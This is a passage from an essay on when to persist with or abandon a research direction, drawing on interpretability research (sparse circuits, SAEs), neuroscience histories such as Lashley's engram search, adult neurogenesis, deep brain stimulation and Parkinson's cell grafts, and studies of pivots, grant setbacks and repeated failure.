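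Some of the claimed interpretability may come from how researchers extract the circuits. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results on three language tasks but presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not match what the models compute. A search for the smallest circuit that can do a task may find one that works differently from the full model.

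Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by studying single weights. They set a weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule must also work on new text.

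About 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Those two models were trained on different kinds of text. In a fairer comparison between two models with the same architecture and training text, 9.6% of the weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Sparse training seems to make weights easier to understand, but most of the nonzero ones still have no reliable short description.

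Gao remains optimistic. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for continuing to seek a full understanding of networks. In it, he compares the two dozen heads in the 2022 circuit with the half-dozen channels and neurons that now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the newer models were trained to be readable.

Anthropic had good reason to stop working on SoLU, but its argument did not rule out sparse weights. Methods for training sparse networks already existed, so someone could have tried Gao and colleagues' approach on a small model several years earlier. It is less clear that an earlier start would have helped anyone understand the models people use, because the approach takes so much compute.

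### Which parts returned

| Direction | Early evidence | Decision | Position in 2025–26 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Some maps barely changed when the network's weights were random | Critics advised dropping methods that failed, but LRP researchers continued | Vision researchers still use maps, and LRP improves tools for reading language models | LRP gained a new use, with rules that avoid the proven fault |
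| Attention weights | Very different weights could give the same prediction | Researchers looking for causes turned to interventions on heads | Attention is one part of larger circuits and is still only partly explained | Researchers could test what heads copy and how that affects the output |
| Readable architectures | SoLU seemed to hide features, and sparse activations could still leave neurons polysemantic | Anthropic turned to SAEs | Circuits are about 16 times smaller, but the models need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Researchers made the weights sparse instead of the activations |

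Researchers returned to the goal of readable architectures with a different method. They also revived a tool from saliency research, LRP, which now serves a different purpose in language models. They still use attention weights to see what a head attends to, but they use other methods to find out why a model gave its answer.

A team that had persisted with guided backpropagation, attention heatmaps or SoLU would therefore have gained little from these later successes. People who stayed focused on the goal, or kept improving a reusable tool, were better placed to benefit.

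## Neuroscience: lines of work that were dropped, and what became of them

The histories from interpretability cover about ten years, which is too short to show how most abandoned directions turn out. Neuroscientists have spent over a century studying the brain, a larger and much less accessible network. Some of the directions they dropped came back after 30 or 60 years, while others stayed dropped. These cases can show why a failure misled people and whether anyone could have recognized this at the time, but not how often abandoning a direction is a mistake.

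### Lashley's search for memory traces

In the early twentieth century, the German zoologist Richard Semon proposed that each experience leaves a lasting physical change in the brain, which he called an *engram*. The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent about three decades searching for where rats store engrams. He trained rats to run mazes or tell visual patterns apart, damaged part of the cortex (the brain's outer layer), and tested what they remembered. According to *Synaptic Clustering and Memory Formation*, the rats' memory suffered wherever the damage was, so Lashley concluded that engrams spread broadly through the brain. In 1950 he joked that "Learning is just not possible" sometimes seemed to be the only conclusion the evidence allowed (quoted in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*).

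Lashley's results were good evidence against the idea that a rat stores its memory of a maze in one spot in the cortex, since one of his cuts should then have erased it, but they were almost no evidence against engrams. If a memory involves cells in many regions, a rat that loses one region still has the others, so the search for a single site would fail whether engrams exist or not. The likelihood ratio for the existence of engrams was therefore close to 1, and three decades of these failures should hardly have changed anyone's confidence that engrams exist.

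Lesions were poorly suited to finding a scattered set of cells. A cut destroys every cell in one place, including cells that have nothing to do with the memory, and spares the relevant cells elsewhere. Mazes were also an awkward task because a rat can find its way by sight, smell or touch. Lesions worked better for studying simpler learning. In the 1980s, Richard Thompson's group taught rabbits to blink at a tone and found that destroying a tiny area of the cerebellum abolished the learned blink.

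Testing for a scattered engram required a way to mark the cells that were active during one experience and control them later. Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT managed this in 2012, and Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, review the work. The experiment had three steps:

- modify mice so that active neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, but only while the mice are off a drug that blocks the labelling
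- take the mice off the drug and give them mild shocks in one cage, so that the labelled cells are those active while they learn to fear it
- shine light on the labelled cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while the mice are in a different and harmless cage.

The mice froze in the harmless cage as if they remembered the shocks. The laboratory then reactivated cells that had been active in a safe cage while shocking the mice somewhere else, and the mice became afraid of the safe cage. *Revolutions in Neuroscience* counts this false-memory work among the experiments that made the new technique famous.

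Lashley was right that memories are spread out. In 2022, *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* identified engram cells for one fear memory in many regions. The study also illustrates how easily a tool can miss such cells. The first experiments used 20 flashes of light per second, but engram cells in two other areas respond better to four. Someone who had tried only 20 might have concluded that those areas held no part of the memory.

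The word "engram" still implies more than experiments have shown. *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research* points out that switching on the neurons that were active during a behaviour unsurprisingly produces similar behaviour. It also cites evidence that the groups of hippocampal neurons involved in a spatial memory overlap by only about 15% over 30 days. If a memory moves between cells, labelling the cells active on one day does not identify a permanent trace.

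Lashley's successors were right to stop looking for maze memories by cutting out pieces of cortex. It was sensible to pause the search for engrams, rather than abandon it, until somebody could label cells by their activity. That took 62 years. More lesion experiments would not have shortened the wait, because the new tools came from genetics and from research on light-sensitive proteins in algae.

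### New neurons in adult brains

For most of the twentieth century, neuroscientists believed that adult mammals do not grow new neurons. In the 1960s Joseph Altman, at MIT, injected rats with radioactive thymidine, a building block of DNA that cells take up when they divide. Some of the labelled cells in adult rats looked like neurons. Few people followed this up. The microscopes and stains of the time could not clearly distinguish a small neuron from a glial cell, a type of supporting brain cell already known to divide.

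Pasko Rakic of Yale then used a similar method on rhesus monkeys. In 1985 he reported examining their brains between three days and six years after the injections and finding no heavily labelled cell shaped like a neuron in any region. The study was careful, and monkeys are much closer to humans than rats are, so it strengthened the view that any new neurons in rodents had little relevance to people.

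The revival in the 1990s depended on a better label. Researchers gave animals BrdU, a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, and then stained the tissue for proteins found only in neurons. A cell with both markers was hard to dismiss as glia. Doctors had already given BrdU to some cancer patients to trace their tumours. *Adult Neurogenesis* describes how Eriksson and colleagues (1998) obtained the brains of five such patients, aged 57 to 72, after their deaths and found new neurons in the hippocampus. The following year Rakic himself, with David Kornack, reported new neurons in the hippocampus of adult macaques.

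Rakic's 1985 conclusion was therefore too broad, but later studies supported much of it, finding little or no sign that adults replace neurons in most of the cortex. Rakic and his readers were equally wrong to treat one negative result as if it covered every region equally well.

Researchers still dispute whether adult humans grow useful numbers of new neurons, which shows how hard it can be to interpret a negative result even with modern tools. One line of evidence uses Cold War nuclear bomb tests, which raised the level of radioactive carbon in the air. A neuron's DNA keeps the carbon it had when the cell formed, so its level of radioactive carbon gives an approximate date of birth. According to *Sex Steroids, Adult Neurogenesis, and Inflammation in CNS Homeostasis, Degeneration, and Repair*, Spalding and colleagues (2013) used this method to estimate that an adult hippocampus gains about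 700 neurons a day. About a third of its neurons can be replaced, and at that rate 1.75% of those are replaced each year.

Two studies in 2018 then reached opposite conclusions from tissue taken after death or during surgery. Sorrells and colleagues found many young neurons in infants but none in adults, while Boldrini and colleagues found thousands even in old people. Petrik and Encinas (2019) point out in *Of Mice and Men* that both conclusions cannot be true. Both teams looked for proteins that immature neurons make. The infant tissue served as a positive control for Sorrells and colleagues, because it showed that their stains could detect young neurons. But critics replied that these proteins can fade if tissue is not preserved soon enough, so a control on one set of samples does not guarantee that the stain works on another.

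In 2025 Dumitru and colleagues measured the activity of many genes in single cell nuclei, rather than relying on a few stains. They studied tissue from people up to 78 years old and found dividing precursors of neurons in adults as well as children. This is strong evidence that neurogenesis can continue in adulthood. But the number of precursors varied greatly from person to person, and finding them does not show how many mature neurons they produce or whether those neurons matter. The study came from the same Swedish laboratory as the bomb-carbon study and shares some of its researchers, but it used a different method. In January 2026, *Neurogenesis and Neuroinflammation in Dialogue* still called the human evidence "strikingly divided".

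The field seems to have abandoned Altman's work too early. His result was positive, but the cells he identified as new neurons might have been glia, and a few laboratories could have worked on resolving this doubt. Michael Kaplan did so in the 1970s with an electron microscope and found new neurons in adult rats, but other researchers doubted his work too. Some of the missing evidence was therefore available for about twenty years before the field took it seriously.

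### Memory transfer in flatworms

In the 1950s and 1960s, James McConnell of the University of Michigan claimed that flatworms could acquire memories by eating other flatworms. He paired a light with an electric shock until the worms contracted at the light alone, then chopped them up and fed them to untrained worms. The worms that ate them seemed to learn faster. McConnell suspected that RNA, a molecule that cells copy from DNA, carried the memory.

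Later experiments challenged every step of the claim. In 1964 the biochemists Edward Bennett and Melvin Calvin reported that they could not train flatworms reliably. The same year, Hartry and colleagues found that worms also did better after eating worms that had only been exposed to light or handled, so the benefit was not a specific memory. Other laboratories tried injecting rats with material from the brains of trained rats, and in 1966 a group of 23 researchers reported that they had found no transfer. Most researchers had left the field by the mid-1970s.

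These failures were much more informative than Lashley's. They came from different people using different animals and training methods, so a single faulty tool could not explain them all. Hartry and colleagues had also proposed and tested a simpler explanation for the original success. Supporters could still say the effect depended on delicate conditions, but they could not specify those conditions well enough for others to reproduce it.

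A 2018 sea slug experiment made headlines as a vindication. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) shocked slugs on the tail on two days. A light touch then made the slugs pull in their siphon, a breathing tube, for 56 seconds on average, compared with about one second in untrained slugs. The researchers extracted RNA from the nervous systems of both groups and injected it into new slugs. A day later, the seven slugs given RNA from shocked slugs withdrew the siphon for 38 seconds on average, compared with 5 seconds for the seven given RNA from untrained slugs. The person timing the reflex did not know which RNA each slug had received.

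The experiment went further than the flatworm studies. Blocking DNA methylation, a chemical process that helps control which genes are active, removed the effect. The average was 1.4 seconds with the blocker and 36 seconds without it, though the group without it had only three slugs. In a dish, the RNA also made sensory neurons easier to excite, but not motor neurons, which matches part of what real training does.

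*Sensitization*, however, is a general increase in responsiveness after something unpleasant. A sensitized slug has not linked one event with another, as McConnell said his worms had linked light with shock. RNA that makes sensory neurons more excitable could make a slug more responsive without carrying any information about what happened to the donor. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* calls the study the strongest challenge so far to the view that memories are stored in the connections between neurons. That may be true, but the study is one laboratory's result from small groups, and it gives little support to the claim that learning can be transferred between animals by feeding or injection.

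Dropping memory transfer research still looks right. The 2018 team developed its experiment from years of work on how slugs learn, and used methods for studying gene regulation that did not exist in the 1960s. Researchers who had continued the worm-feeding experiments for those 50 years would have been unlikely to reach the same result sooner.

### Deep brain stimulation for depression

Clinical research is a harder test of when to stop, because its trials have control groups and quantitative results, and continuing can harm people. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a device like a pacemaker. It works well for the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. In 2005 Helen Mayberg and colleagues tried it on the subcallosal cingulate, an area that is overactive in depression, in six patients whom other treatments had not helped, and four improved.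 According to *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation*, the researchers then added 14 patients, and 55% of the whole group had responded at the last follow-up, up to six years after surgery.

These patients had been severely ill for a long time. *A Decade of Progress in Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subcallosal Cingulate* reports that patients were eligible only if their current episode had lasted at least a year and they had not responded to at least four treatments. Few such people recover on their own, so the early results, though they lacked a control group, were a good reason to run a larger trial.

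The device maker St. Jude Medical sponsored that trial, called BROADEN. Surgeons implanted electrodes in 90 patients. For six months, 60 received stimulation and the other 30 had their devices switched off. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew who was in which group. Twelve patients with stimulation (20%) and five without it (17%) responded, meaning that their symptoms fell by at least 40%. The sponsor stopped recruiting after a futility analysis suggested that the full trial was unlikely to succeed.

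The difference of 3 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points in favour of no stimulation to 20 points in favour of stimulation. BROADEN was therefore strong evidence against the large effect that the early studies had suggested, at least within six months and with the electrode placement used. It could not rule out a moderate effect, and a treatment that helped an extra 15% of people for whom everything else had failed would still be worth having.

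After the blinded phase, all the patients could receive stimulation, and after two years about half had responded. The treatment's supporters cited this figure, but it is weak evidence because no comparison group remained to show how many would have improved anyway. People tend to enter depression trials when they are at their worst, and some later drift back towards their usual state. Patients and doctors also knew that the device was on, which can affect both how patients feel and how doctors rate them. Medication and stimulation settings could change too. If patients who are doing badly leave a study, the average outcome among those who remain improves.

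A second target, the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, had a similar history. *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports that 53% of patients responded to stimulation there after a year and 71% in the longer term when everyone knew they were receiving it, but the randomised trial failed. The same gap between uncontrolled and controlled studies at two targets is harder to blame on one badly placed set of electrodes.

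Bergfeld and colleagues (2016) used a better test for a slow benefit. In their Dutch trial, they first spent up to a year adjusting the stimulation for each of 25 patients. Then 16 of those patients went through two blinded periods in random order, one with the device on and one with it off. On a standard depression scale, where higher scores are worse, they averaged about 14 with stimulation and 23 without it. This suggests that some patients depend on the stimulation, although switching off a device they were used to might itself have made them feel worse, and they could often have guessed which period they were in.

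BROADEN's investigators and others proposed that the electrodes had missed the right nerve fibres and that six months of treatment was too short. Both explanations came after the result, but researchers can test them. *Characterizing the therapeutic response to deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, published soon after the trial closed, says that each approach must define its exact target, suitable patients, the time course of the response and the symptoms it affects. Surgeons now often use brain scans to aim at a point where several fibre bundles meet. In 2024 Abbott, which had bought St. Jude Medical, began a new randomised trial called TRANSCEND. If it fails with better targeting and longer treatment, those two explanations will be much harder to defend.

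Stopping the BROADEN trial early was reasonable because continuing would have put more patients through brain surgery to answer a question whose answer was already fairly clear. It would have taken more evidence to justify abandoning brain stimulation for depression altogether, since this was a single trial that tested only one way of doing it.

### Cell grafts for Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that release dopamine, a chemical needed to control movement. In the late 1980s surgeons began replacing these neurons with developing ones from aborted fetuses. Results varied, but some patients improved so much that they stopped taking medication, and brain scans showed that the grafts were working. Stamper, Bulstrode and Barker (2026), in *Stem cell treatments and Parkinson's disease*, recount how these cases led to two trials in the United States that compared grafts with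 sham surgery.

The first trial, published in 2001, had 40 patients aged 34 to 75. *Placebo in Surgical Research* describes how surgeons drilled holes in the skulls of the control group without piercing the membrane around the brain, so that patients could not tell which operation they had received. After a year, patients under 60 with grafts had improved significantly on tests of movement, but older ones had not. The second trial, published in 2003, divided 34 patients into three groups and followed them for two years. According to *Trends in the Molecular Pathogenesis and Clinical Therapeutics of Common Neurodegenerative Disorders*, one group received tissue from one donor on each side of the brain, another from four, and the third had a placebo operation. The four-donor group stayed about the same while the placebo group got worse, but the groups were so small that the difference was not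 statistically significant.

The side effects outweighed the weak benefit. In the first trial, 15% of patients with grafts developed involuntary movements even without medication, and in the second, 56% did. Some needed further brain surgery to control them. Meanwhile, deep brain stimulation was proving successful for Parkinson's disease, which gave doctors a better alternative for the same patients, and interest in grafts faded.

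Researchers later found plausible reasons for both problems. The grafts probably contained neurons that release serotonin, another signalling chemical, and these may have caused the involuntary movements. Younger patients with milder disease also seemed to benefit more. In 2010 a European group began TRANSEURO, a trial designed around such patients. Each side of a patient's brain needed tissue from three fetuses, and the supply was unreliable. Stamper and colleagues report that the team had to cancel 87 planned operations. According to *Persistent dyskinesias in patients with fetal tissue transplantation for Parkinson disease*, 11 patients had received grafts by 2018. The results were again variable, and the trial showed that fetal tissue could never be a routine treatment even if it worked.

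The idea survived because laboratories had found another source of cells: stem cells, which can multiply indefinitely and turn into any type of cell. Early attempts produced the wrong kind of dopamine neuron, and few survived in rats. Biologists made progress when they learned which precursor cells give rise to the right kind during normal development and adjusted their methods to imitate that process. By 2025, teams in Japan, the United States and South Korea had published small trials in patients.

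| Trial | Patients | Control group | Effect on movement | Involuntary movements caused by the graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal tissue, 2001 | 40 | Sham surgery | Better in patients under 60 only | 15% |
| Fetal tissue, 2003 | 34 | Placebo surgery | No significant difference overall | 56% |
| Bemdaneprocel (stem cells), 2025 | 12 | None | Mean improvement of 8.6 points at the low dose, 23.0 at the high dose | None |
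| STEM-PD (stem cells), 2026 | 8 | None | Median improvement of 3 points at the low dose, worsening of 9 at the high dose | None |

The figures for BlueRock's bemdaneprocel come from *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy*. Those for STEM-PD, which used a different cell product, come from *Human embryonic stem cell-derived dopaminergic cells for Parkinson's disease* (Paul, Bjartmarz and colleagues, 2026). Patients given the higher dose improved more in one trial and deteriorated in the other, so neither result is strong evidence about the effect of dose. Patients in STEM-PD reduced their medication by 16% at the low dose and 28% at the high dose, but they and their doctors knew that they had received cells. One patient died of a fungal lung infection ten weeks after the operation, while taking drugs to prevent graft rejection.

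The safety results are more reliable. Neither trial found tumours, a known danger with stem cells, or the involuntary movements that were a major reason the earlier work ended. The absence of those movements supports the serotonin explanation, since the new cell preparations are meant to exclude serotonin neurons, but 20 patients followed for one or two years are too few to settle the question.

By late 2026 the treatment was advancing on two different standards of evidence. Jackon (2026) reports in *Japan grants conditional, limited approval to a stem cell-based therapy for Parkinson’s* that Japan conditionally approved Amchepry, another stem-cell product, in March. The Japanese trial behind it had treated seven patients without a control group. News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital* describes the first operation since the approval,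 performed in early October on a woman in her fifties. BlueRock's trial, which began in September 2025, instead compares bemdaneprocel with sham surgery in about 102 patients. In November 2026, *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells* still described that trial as designed to assess whether the treatment works.

Stamper and colleagues note that some researchers consider so large a trial premature. In the earlier trials, scans never showed dopamine activity returning to normal, and BlueRock chose its doses on the assumption that only about 5% of the cells would survive. If the trial fails, people may give up on cell grafts even if the dose or the surgery was at fault. This is a real risk of testing an immature method in a trial that everyone will treat as decisive. But fetal grafts also looked promising until researchers ran controlled trials. Barker, who worked on both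 that review and STEM-PD, has spent decades on these grafts, and researchers could go on refining the method in small uncontrolled trials indefinitely.

The retreat after 2003 was therefore mostly right. Surgeons stopped giving patients a treatment that often harmed them, while laboratories kept working on the cells, which was cheaper and endangered nobody. If the laboratories had stopped too, this line of research might have been lost.

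### A positive control with 3,510 transistors

In most of these cases, researchers could not check their methods against a brain they already understood, because no such brain exists. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a computer chip instead. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had asked in 2002 whether his colleagues could fix a radio with their usual methods, and Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had made a similar argument about computers.

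Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect, so the pair could simulate it exactly and record every transistor while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Engineers understand the chip at every level, from single transistors to the units that add numbers and fetch instructions, so a good method should have recovered at least some of that organisation.

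"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip, as Lashley had removed pieces of cortex. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. None of these is specialised for a particular game, though a neuroscientist might have concluded from the results that some were Donkey Kong transistors. Each is part of a simple operation, such as addition, that one game needed during start-up and another did not.

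Next they looked for transistors whose activity tracked something in the outside world, as neuroscientists often do with neurons. The activity of several varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though none of those they examined had a direct role in setting it. Averaging the activity of whole areas produced rhythms much like brain waves, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between areas detected some real connections and missed others, including an obvious one from the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running results, to the other registers.

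The best result came from a method that summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few patterns. Applied to Space Invaders, it found six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but knowing they exist does little to explain how the chip processes instructions.

The methods had failed their positive control in two ways. They did not find the organisation that was there, so failing to find such organisation in a brain would be only weak evidence that it is absent. They also produced convincing results that were wrong or trivial, so similar results in a brain should also count for less. More data would not have solved this, since Jonas and Kording already had a complete record.

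The chip was an imperfect stand-in for a brain, which has more redundancy, has neurons with far more connections than a transistor, and evolved rather than being engineered. Jonas and Kording also observed only three games starting up, which uses a small part of what the chip can do. They point out that a task isolating one operation would have made the lesions easier to interpret. The test is therefore stronger evidence against the routine use of these methods than against careful experiments with well-chosen tasks, such as Thompson's on blinking in rabbits. Neuroscientists did not abandon their methods because of the test, and a single control on such a different system was not sufficient reason to do so.

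### What is easier in an artificial network

An interpretability researcher can read every activation in a network, change any weight, undo the change, and run the same input again. Each of these is impossible or very difficult in a living brain. Removing a neuron from a network takes a line of code, while each of Lashley's lesions was irreversible and required an operation, a recovery period and weeks of testing. Failed experiments on people can also injure them, for example by causing involuntary movements, and experiments on a network don't carry this risk.

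Interpretability teams can't reasonably blame their tools for as long as neuroscientists could. Lashley had no way to label active cells, and Altman depended on stains that others had yet to develop. A team that blames a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can often test that explanation within weeks, by running the SAE on synthetic data or on a small network built to follow a known program. Arora and colleagues overturned an accepted comparison between neurons and SAE features largely by recording a different set of numbers. Inadequate tools were a good reason to keep an idea alive for decades in neuroscience, but an interpretability team that gives this reason should also say how it will test it and by when.

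Missing tools in interpretability have tended to arrive within a few years, which makes pausing a research direction more attractive than it was for neuroscientists waiting for the tools to find engrams. Some tools are still slow to build. Training sparse networks is expensive, and the language models that now describe neurons well did not exist in 2020.

Some interpretability researchers with a background in neuroscience think that easy access to a model's internals will help less than their colleagues expect. They think poor access was never the main obstacle in neuroscience, and that interpretability has more to learn from neuroscience's failures than from its successes. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is good evidence for this view, because they had the kind of access that interpretability researchers have, to a much smaller system, and still learned little.

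Several of the difficulties do carry over to interpretability. A part's effect depends on what the rest of the system is doing. In the GPT-2 circuit for choosing the right name, backup heads take over when researchers switch off the main ones, much as a damaged brain can compensate. A unit's activity can also track a property unrelated to its function, as the transistors' activity tracked brightness, and a neuron's label can seem convincing because of which texts researchers chose to examine. Researchers also have no agreed test for whether they understand a large network, whereas Jonas and Kording could check their results against an engineering textbook.

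Even so, interpretability researchers have produced some explanations of the kind Jonas and Kording were looking for. The account of how a small network does modular addition describes an algorithm, and researchers used the circuit for nested lists to predict an error that was then observed. In both cases, researchers chose a task that isolates one operation and intervened on the parts they thought were involved, instead of recording everything and looking for patterns. This approach has so far worked best on small networks and narrow tasks, and it is unclear how far it will extend.

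If a method works on a network people already understand but explains nothing useful about a real model, more data from the same method will probably not help, and the team needs a different question or direction.

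## Studies of many projects: what persisting and switching cost

Most of the neuroscience directions described above came back in some form, but they are a poor guide to how often abandoned directions recover, because people seldom write histories of directions that never did. Suppose researchers drop 200 directions and ten later succeed. If historians write up eight of those ten and only two of the other 190, someone who reads all ten histories will think that 80% of abandoned directions later succeed, when the real figure is 5%. Reading more histories won't correct this estimate if historians keep choosing their subjects in the same way.

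The remedy is to start from a full list of papers, grant applications or drug trials and follow all of them, whatever the outcome. Several large studies have done this, though each still has some selection problem.

### How often neglected work comes back

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then a burst of citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22.4 million papers. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and added up how far the years in between fell short:

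B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations t years after publication, ℓₜ is the height of the line that year, and the sum runs up to the best year. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. One with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20, scores 90.

Only about 1% of the papers scored above 33, so even this modest kind of late recognition is uncommon. That figure is also too high as a base rate, because Ke and colleagues left out 12.8 million papers that nobody had cited. Including them would lower it to about 0.6%. But the scores form a continuous range with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so extreme cases are not anomalies. One such case is the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, whose citations rose sharply in 1994.

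Neglected papers are imperfect evidence about abandoned directions, because nobody may ever have tested their ideas, and a burst of citations may mean only that people found a use for a paper's method. Still, two patterns are suggestive. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, so a team that pauses a direction should watch neighbouring fields as well as its own. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that a paper's chance of revival falls steeply the longer it goes almost uncited, but depends less on time if it keeps getting a few citations. That fits the argument for leaving a few people on a weak direction, although papers that keep being cited may simply be better.

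### What it costs to switch

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work by comparing the journals they cited in a new work with those they had cited before. Across millions of papers and patents, the further researchers moved, the less impact the new work had.

People may pivot because their old work was going badly, which would make pivoting look worse than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore also examined external shocks, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and found a penalty there too. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) is an anonymous review of an earlier version. The reviewer praised the data but thought the work had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain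 part of the result.

Established researchers who change fields leave behind their expertise, reputation and contacts. Only the lost expertise makes the new work worse, but the other losses can also reduce its citations. One way to separate these effects is to study people who have little reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) does this with 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one American university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme.

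After controlling for grades, test scores and other differences, an average-sized pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. Among those who enrolled, it lowered the rate of graduating at any given time by 10.7%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 19%. Xiang and colleagues found no compensating benefit, as pivoters published about as much as other students, were cited about as often, and were no more likely to have an exceptional success.

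The PhD study is still observational. Pivoters had slightly lower undergraduate grades and may have differed in ways the university did not record. The study also measures harm to the person who moves, but a field may gain from newcomers even if they do no better than anyone else.

Both studies are about moves between fields, such as from physics to sociology. An interpretability team that switches from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to linear probes keeps its models, its colleagues and most of its code, and still cites mostly the same papers. This would probably barely count as a pivot on Hill and colleagues' measure. The penalty matters more to someone thinking of leaving interpretability, or to a lab that wants to move its interpretability staff to unrelated work.

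### Setbacks and repeated failures

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 young scientists who narrowly missed a major research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 561 who narrowly won one. The two groups looked the same beforehand, but the winners got an average of $1.3 million over five years.

One near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. Yet the near-miss applicants who stayed seemed to do better than those who won funding. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

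The unsuccessful applicants who stayed in science may have done better because weaker applicants left, rather than because failure improved them. Suppose half of the unsuccessful applicants write highly cited papers 20% of the time and the other half 10%, for an average of 15%. If 20 out of every 100 leave, all from the weaker half, the average among the rest rises to about 16% even though nobody has improved. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by removing some of the least successful winners until both groups had lost equally many people, which narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it.

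A later replication with six funders, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, makes the encouraging reading much less likely. It found the same gap among people who applied again, but no clear difference when it included everyone near the threshold. Unfunded researchers probably reapply mainly when their work has gone well in the meantime, and removing a few weak winners does not correct for that. One reviewer noted that a single funder seemed to account for the effect.

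There is stronger evidence that setbacks make people leave. The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* reports that, in another comparison, applicants just below the funding cutoff won half as much money over the next eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for less. This resembles the hot stove effect, since an applicant who stops applying never learns that the first rejection was bad luck. But narrowly missing a grant is almost no evidence about the quality of a research direction, so these studies of how discouragement affects people don't show how a team should respond when a method fails a serious test.

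Repeated failures are closer to that situation. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed 139,091 NIH applicants, 253,579 people involved in startups, and 3,178 terrorist organisations, for which "success" meant a fatal attack. In all three groups, those who eventually succeeded had failed about as many times in a row as those who gave up.

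People who went on to succeed made each new attempt sooner than the last, and by the second failure their timing was visibly different from that of people who didn't. Their second attempts also tended to be better than their first, though for NIH grants this improvement was not significant at the 5% level. Those who didn't go on to succeed neither sped up nor improved.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a simple model. An attempt has many parts, and for each part a person either makes a new version or reuses the best of the last k versions. The chance of making a new one is

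p = (1 − x)^α

where x is the quality of the best remembered version, from 0 to 1. People with a low α keep reworking parts that are already good. If k is below 1/α, they forget good versions faster than they find better ones, so their attempts stop improving. With α at 0.5, for example, the threshold is two past attempts. Slightly above the threshold, the same person improves steadily. People who stagnate in this model work at least as hard as the others, but spend the effort replacing things that worked.

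An interpretability team could ask the same questions about its own failed attempts: whether each takes less time than the last, whether each comes closer to working, and whether the team has kept the parts that worked. Asking these questions is more useful than counting failures. However, Yin and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they sorted people into groups, and the differences between groups are averages with many exceptions.

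The measure of improvement also has to track the project's goal. A grant applicant's goal is to get a grant, so a better score is real progress. Google DeepMind's SAE team might have looked like a future success by Yin and colleagues' criteria in 2024, because its scores kept improving even though they were uninformative.

### Funders that tolerate early failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, gives its scientists five-year terms, a lenient first review and up to two years of further money if it drops them, so they can have a few bad years without immediately losing their funding. An ordinary NIH grant typically lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is harder to renew after a failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious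 prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group.

The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and almost twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. This makes it less likely that the institute had simply picked better scientists, since better scientists should not fail more often. Selection could still explain the results, because the panels may have been good at spotting people who were about to take risks. HHMI scientists also had more money, and per dollar they published no more than the others.

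The two groups did equally well for about three years after the appointments. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a strict review at year three would have found no benefit from the extra freedom.

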